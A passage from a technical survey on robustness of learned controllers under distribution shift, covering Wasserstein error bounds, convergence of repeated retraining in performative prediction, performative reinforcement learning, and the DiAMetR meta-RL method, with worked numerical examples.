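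Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give more direct evidence. They trained on 20 tasks and tested on 20 others, using eight random seeds and three ways of training the encoder. The usual schedule updates the encoder once per policy update. They also tried two or three encoder updates per policy update, and one encoder update for every two or three policy updates. The usual schedule fell short of the best final return across the benchmarks. Schedules with fewer encoder updates per policy update outperformed it in more cases than schedules with more did.

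Choosing the best of five schedules after seeing the test returns favours the alternatives, since one of them would often win by chance. In another test, with a four-legged robot, the researchers trained the encoder first and then froze it. This removes the shift completely but gave worse results than joint training. A stable description does not help much if it leaves out task information the policy needs.

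## Shifted distributions of tasks and data

When the mix of tasks changes after training, the Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned map limit how far the average error can rise. A similar bound applies when the training data change, and it also determines whether repeated retraining converges when each deployed model influences the data used to train the next one.

### Average error on shifted tasks

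Let e(θ) = d(f̂(θ), f(θ)) be the error of the learned map f̂ on task θ. As in the nearest-task bound, the error changes by at most (L + L̂)·d(θ, θ′) between tasks θ and θ′, where L and L̂ are the constants of the true and the learned map. The cheapest transport plan between the training distribution p and the distribution in use q pairs each training task with a task in use. Averaging the change in error over these pairs gives

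E_q[e] ≤ E_p[e] + (L + L̂)·W1(p, q).

This bound is the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses for shifts in data. By the full duality, W1(p, q) equals the largest value of E_q[g] − E_p[g] over all functions g with Lipschitz constant 1. So if we know only that the error has Lipschitz constant L + L̂, no smaller bound on its increase is possible.

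Suppose a = 0.25 and b = r = 1 in the two gain maps, and each learned map is as steep as the true one. If W1 is 0.1, the average error can rise by up to 0.053 for the ordinary regulator and 0.267 for the robust controller. The robust gains lie between −0.25 and 0, so a learner that keeps its output in this range is never wrong by more than 0.25, and the 0.267 bound adds no information. Even 0.053 is 42% of the range of the ordinary gains.

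The robust controller's error can be as large as its bound allows. Suppose that q is always 0 in training and always 0.1 in use, so the correct gain falls from 0 to −0.133. If the learned gain instead rises to 0.133, the error is 0.267, which equals the bound. But this learned gain changes in the wrong direction. With a learned gain of −1.2q, the error would be only 0.013. The bound also holds if we replace L + L̂ with the Lipschitz constant of the error, which for this second gain is 0.133 instead of 2.53. To estimate that constant, though, we need to know the correct controllers for some of the new tasks.

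The bound can also be loose because W1 counts movement between tasks that the learner already handles well. Suppose q is uniform between 0 and 0.8 in training and between 0.1 and 0.9 in use, so W1 is 0.1. If the learned gain is exact on the whole training range, it can be wrong only for the eighth of tasks above 0.8, which are on average 0.05 from the nearest training task. Averaging the nearest-task bound gives 0.0033 for the ordinary regulator and 0.017 for the robust controller, a sixteenth of the W1 bound in each case. The W1 bound is more useful if the learner is accurate on average but not everywhere, because the shift may make the tasks that the learner handles badly more common.

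### What the bound requires

A meaningful distance between tasks is hard to define when the tasks are written instructions. "Delete the records of customers who left" and "delete the records of customers who have not left" differ by a few letters, but the correct actions affect entirely different records. If we measure distance by counting changed letters, the Lipschitz constant L is very large. If we measure it by how much the correct actions differ, L is 1, but computing this distance requires knowing the correct actions, which the learner is supposed to find.

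The constant L̂ of a neural network is also usually unknown, and multiplying its layers' stretch factors can greatly overestimate it. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network as a whole never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 3. Some researchers therefore assume a constant. Zhang and colleagues assume one for the policy's dependence on the task description, without measuring it. In their result, doubling this constant at least quadruples the number of extra samples the encoder needs for the return to keep rising.

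Finally, we need to know W1 before the system meets the new tasks. Even if we can sample those tasks, estimating W1 accurately in high dimensions takes many samples. In the finite-sample analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/δᵐ, where δ is the desired accuracy and m is the dimension of the data. Halving δ in ten dimensions takes about 1,024 times as many samples.

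An engineer can still use the bound in reverse to decide when to retrain. If the ordinary regulator has no training error and can tolerate an average error of 0.02, it is safe while W1 stays below 0.0375. This works for a single cost parameter, which is easy to monitor.

### Training data as the specification

Training is itself a map from a specification to a controller. The specification is the distribution D of the training data, and the output is the vector w of trained parameters. We can bound the Lipschitz constant of this map by viewing training as repeated gradient steps,

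T_D(w) = w − h·E_D[∇ℓ(z; w)],

where z is a data point, ℓ the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient in w, and h the step size. The parameters that minimise the average loss are a fixed point of T_D.

If the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that its slope along any straight line increases at a rate of at least μ > 0, then a gradient step with a small enough step size h is a contraction with modulus 1 − hμ. In the simplest case, where the loss is μw²/2, the step takes w to (1 − hμ)w.

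Assume also that the gradient is M-Lipschitz in the data point. By the same transport argument as before, replacing D with D′ changes the average gradient by at most M·W1(D, D′), and so changes the output of T_D by at most h times that. The fixed-point bound gives

‖w_D − w_D′‖ ≤ hM·W1(D, D′)/(hμ) = (M/μ)·W1(D, D′).

The step size cancels, as it should, because it does not affect where the minimum is.

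Suppose a system learns a gain k from a teacher's demonstrations, which are pairs of a state x and an action u, by minimising the average of (kx − u)²/2. If all demonstrations start from x = 1 or x = −1, then μ = 1, and if they start from 0.1 or −0.1, then μ = 0.01. When only the actions change, M = |x|, so the constant M/μ is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. In the second case, if the teacher's action is too high by 0.01 at x = 0.1 and too low by 0.01 at x = −0.1, the learned gain rises by 0.1, which equals the bound of 10 × 0.01.

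This error barely affects the loss on the demonstrations. After a shift, keeping the old parameters gives a loss at most (B/2)·(M/μ)²·W1² higher than retraining would, where B is the greatest rate at which the slope of the average loss increases. For the demonstrations near zero, this bound is 0.00005. But if the system later reaches x = 1, its action is wrong by 0.1. A low loss on data from a narrow range of states is therefore weak evidence that the controller is right elsewhere.

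Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function or the loss. If the loss were strongly convex, it would be lower halfway between the two sets of parameters, but there the two units are identical and the network usually fits worse. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions.

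A penalty on large weights can create curvature around a minimum, and M/μ is then a local Lipschitz constant for small shifts. But the penalty doesn't stop training from reaching a different minimum after a slight change in the data. Comparing predictions instead of weights avoids the swapping problem, and squared error is strongly convex in the predictions. Even so, two very different functions may tie for the lowest loss, just as two distant policies can under a KL penalty.

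### When deployment changes the data

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

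Write D(w) for the distribution of data after the deployment of a model with parameters w. Perdomo and colleagues assume that this response is Lipschitz with a constant ε:

W1(D(w), D(w′)) ≤ ε·‖w − w′‖.

Suppose the developer retrains the model to convergence on the new data after each deployment. A change in the deployed model changes the data by at most ε times as much, and a change in the data changes the retrained model by at most M/μ times as much. One round of retraining is therefore Lipschitz with constant εM/μ. If this constant is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model, meaning one that is optimal for the data it produces. After t rounds, the model's distance from the stable model is at most (εM/μ)ᵗ times its initial distance.

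A navigation app might predict the travel time across a bridge as the average time on recent days. Averaging minimises half the squared error, so M = μ = 1. If the app predicts 30 minutes, the crossing takes 30 minutes. Each minute added to the prediction deters enough drivers to cut the actual time by ε minutes. The table shows the predictions when the app starts at 32 minutes and retrains after each deployment.

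| Round of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 1.5, last two rounds of data pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 30.1 |

The error halves each round at ε = 0.5 and grows by half each round at ε = 1.5. Even at ε = 1.5, a prediction of 30 would be stable if the app made it.

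The last column shows that changing the training rule can restore convergence. When the app trains on the last two rounds together, the errors partly cancel and eventually shrink by about 13% per round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on such combinations of past data has the same stable points as ordinary retraining. Combining rounds would not help in this example if the actual time rose with the prediction, because successive errors would then have the same sign.

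### How sharp the threshold is

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of their assumptions does not hold. Their example without strong convexity has the loss Mzw, with w between −1 and 1, and data z that always equal εw when w is deployed. If the deployed w is slightly positive, retraining changes it to −1, then to 1, and so on forever, however small ε is. Discounted problems have similar jumps, because a tiny change in values can switch the best action. Adding a quadratic penalty to the loss removes the jump, much as an entropy bonus does in those problems.

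*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) describes the original conditions as both necessary and sufficient. They are necessary only to guarantee convergence for every problem, so a particular problem may converge without them.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated repeated retraining of a bank's loan model. They used 18,357 loan records with ten features and assumed that applicants could manipulate three of them, such as the number of open credit lines. Each applicant lowered each of these features by ε times its weight in the model. The condition for convergence required ε to be below about 0.02, and of the values they tried, only 0.01 met it. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. A version that takes a single gradient step per deployment also converged for small ε, although none of the values they tried met its stricter condition.

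A discontinuous response is a more serious problem. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no single prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold, as when a bank refuses every loan above a certain predicted risk.

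Slow responses can make retraining more stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss environments in which only some people react to each new model. If only half of the bridge's traffic adjusts after each deployment, the app's error at ε = 1.5 is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 each round, so it shrinks quickly. If the developer waits for all drivers to adjust before retraining, the factor is again −1.5 and the predictions diverge.

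The evidence for these thresholds comes mostly from theory and simulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer sees only the response to the deployed model, and that people may take years to react, for example by changing their finances before they apply for another loan. Most experiments therefore add an artificial response to an existing dataset. The survey describes cases as easier when a prediction changes the outcome but not the features, as when a school gives extra help to students who are predicted to drop out.

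### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model is optimal for the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that model produces. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2w if the model predicts 0.5 + w. The stable model has w = 0.125. It predicts 0.625, which is correct, and its average squared error is 0.2344. The model with the lowest error has w ≈ 0.167. It predicts 0.667 although the true probability is 0.633, and its error is 0.2333. The exaggerated prediction lowers the error because it makes the coin more predictable.

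A bank's model could reduce its prediction error by making risky borrowers more likely to default. The "optimal" model in this literature minimises the developer's loss but can be worse for everyone else.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal parameters differ by at most 2L_zε/μ, where L_z is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data. Stable models are also easier to find and verify. A developer can check a model's stability using only the data that model produces, but checking optimality requires knowing how the data would respond to every other model.

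### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to policies that change the rewards and transitions of their own environment. A recommender system, for instance, may change what its users like. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it.

Without regularisation, the total reward is a linear function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A linear objective has no curvature, so the best policy can change abruptly after a small change in the task. Mandal and colleagues add a regularisation term and prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy, under assumptions on how the transitions respond to the policy. Their experiments use a small grid world.

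*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the next environment depend on both the previous one and the policy, as when chatbot users adapt over several weeks. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that all earlier methods find only stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that converges to the optimal policy. As the coin example shows, converging to that policy is an improvement only if the reward includes everything that matters about the changed environment.

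### Preparing a policy for unfamiliar tasks

In performative prediction, the developer can respond to a shift by retraining. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, instead prepare for shifts of several sizes before deployment. They study meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to explore a new task and adapt to it within a few episodes. The agent does not receive the task specification, so it may, for example, have to search for a hidden target until it finds a reward. If all training targets lie within one region, the agent learns to search only there and may never find a target just outside it.

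Moving a target slightly across the edge of the region can turn certain success into certain failure, so the error has no finite Lipschitz constant in the target's position. The W1 error bound therefore does not cover this failure.

Ajay and colleagues analyse a simplified search in which the agent explores until it finds the target and then always returns to it. The expected number of episodes until it succeeds is 1 divided by the chance of finding the target in one episode. Suppose there are 50 inner and 50 outer locations, and 1% of training targets are in the outer half. The table compares searches that each minimise the expected number of episodes for a different share of outer targets.

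| Share of outer targets the search is designed for | Share of episodes spent in the outer half | Expected episodes if 1% of targets are outer | Expected episodes if 25% are outer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 60 | 178 |
| 25% | 37% | 79 | 93 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for too small a shift nearly doubles the search time in the last column, and preparing for too large a shift wastes time when little has changed. If no training target is in the outer half, a search designed for the training distribution never covers that half, and the expected number of episodes is infinite.

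DiAMetR, a method by Ajay and colleagues, trains a family of policies. The first learns from the original tasks. For each of the others, an adversary shifts the distribution towards tasks that the policy handles badly, up to a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution. After deployment, the agent tries out the policies and increasingly uses the ones that earn more reward.

To create tasks outside the training range, the adversary needs a model of what such tasks look like. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a reward function or a set of dynamics, and measures the shift in the distribution of these numbers. For rewards, the network is built on the assumption that each task has a target location with a reward around it. In the paper's extended version, removing this structure made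 the policies perform worse on shifted tasks, so the method also depends on a good description of which tasks resemble each other.

### What the robot experiments measured

The main experiments used four simulated tasks: a four-legged robot walking to a hidden target, a simple robot moving through unknown wind, a gripper locating an object, and an arm pushing a block. In one test with the four-legged robot, training targets were up to 0.5 units from the start, and test targets lay in rings between 0.5 and 0.7 units away. For the pushed block, test distances went up to 1.0, twice the training maximum.

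W1 is a misleading measure of these shifts. Every target in the nearest ring, which spans radii from 0.5 to 0.55, is within 0.05 of the edge of the training region. But the W1 distance between the training targets and that ring is 0.275, because most of the training targets lie far inside the region.

DiAMetR matched or outperformed three earlier methods (RL², VariBAD and HyperX) on the original and shifted tasks. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead widened. All methods received 250 rounds of experience from the new distribution. DiAMetR used them to choose a policy, while the others used them for further training. Ajay and colleagues ran each experiment with four random seeds and presented the results only in charts.

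For a point robot, the 250 rounds amount to 30,000 time steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm needed more than a million steps to solve five of the new tasks, even after training on the original ones. But DiAMetR needs many tasks from the same shifted distribution to choose a policy, so it would help less if the agent had to succeed on the first unfamiliar task or if the distribution kept changing.

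The advantage was smaller when the four-legged robot was rewarded at every step according to its distance from the target. A single policy with a medium level of preparation then did about as well as choosing among several. This fits the explanation that the earlier methods fail mainly at searching. The robot can tell which way to go from this reward, which changes by at most 0.1 when the target moves by 0.1.

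The best way to prepare for a shift also depended on its form. One variant, in which each policy specialised in a different range of tasks, succeeded almost every time when the test targets lay in separate rings, but did no better than RL² when they lay in discs that included the original region. A developer who knows only the size of the shift therefore cannot tell which variant to use.

### Worst-case training under feedback

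Work on performative prediction takes a similar worst-case approach. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Xue and Sun for developers who have only an estimate of how the data will respond to their model. The method minimises the highest loss over all responses within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate. It cannot cover a response that includes data the estimate rules out, because the divergence is then infinite.

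*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance, which allows data points to move to new values. In each round, an adversary moves the data points to increase the current model's loss, and the developer then trains on the moved points. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this procedure is a contraction.

This kind of robustness can make convergence harder. In the bridge example, suppose the adversary maximizes half the squared prediction error minus 2.5 times the square of the distance it moves each travel time. Each round of retraining then multiplies the app's error by −(5ε + 1)/4, so retraining converges only if ε is below 0.6, whereas ordinary retraining converges for every ε below 1. At ε = 0.7, the robust procedure diverges because the adversary moves each observed time further from the current prediction, which makes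 the next model overshoot. If the adversary could respond to the new model while the developer was still choosing it, the best prediction would again be the plain average, and the limit on ε would return to 1.
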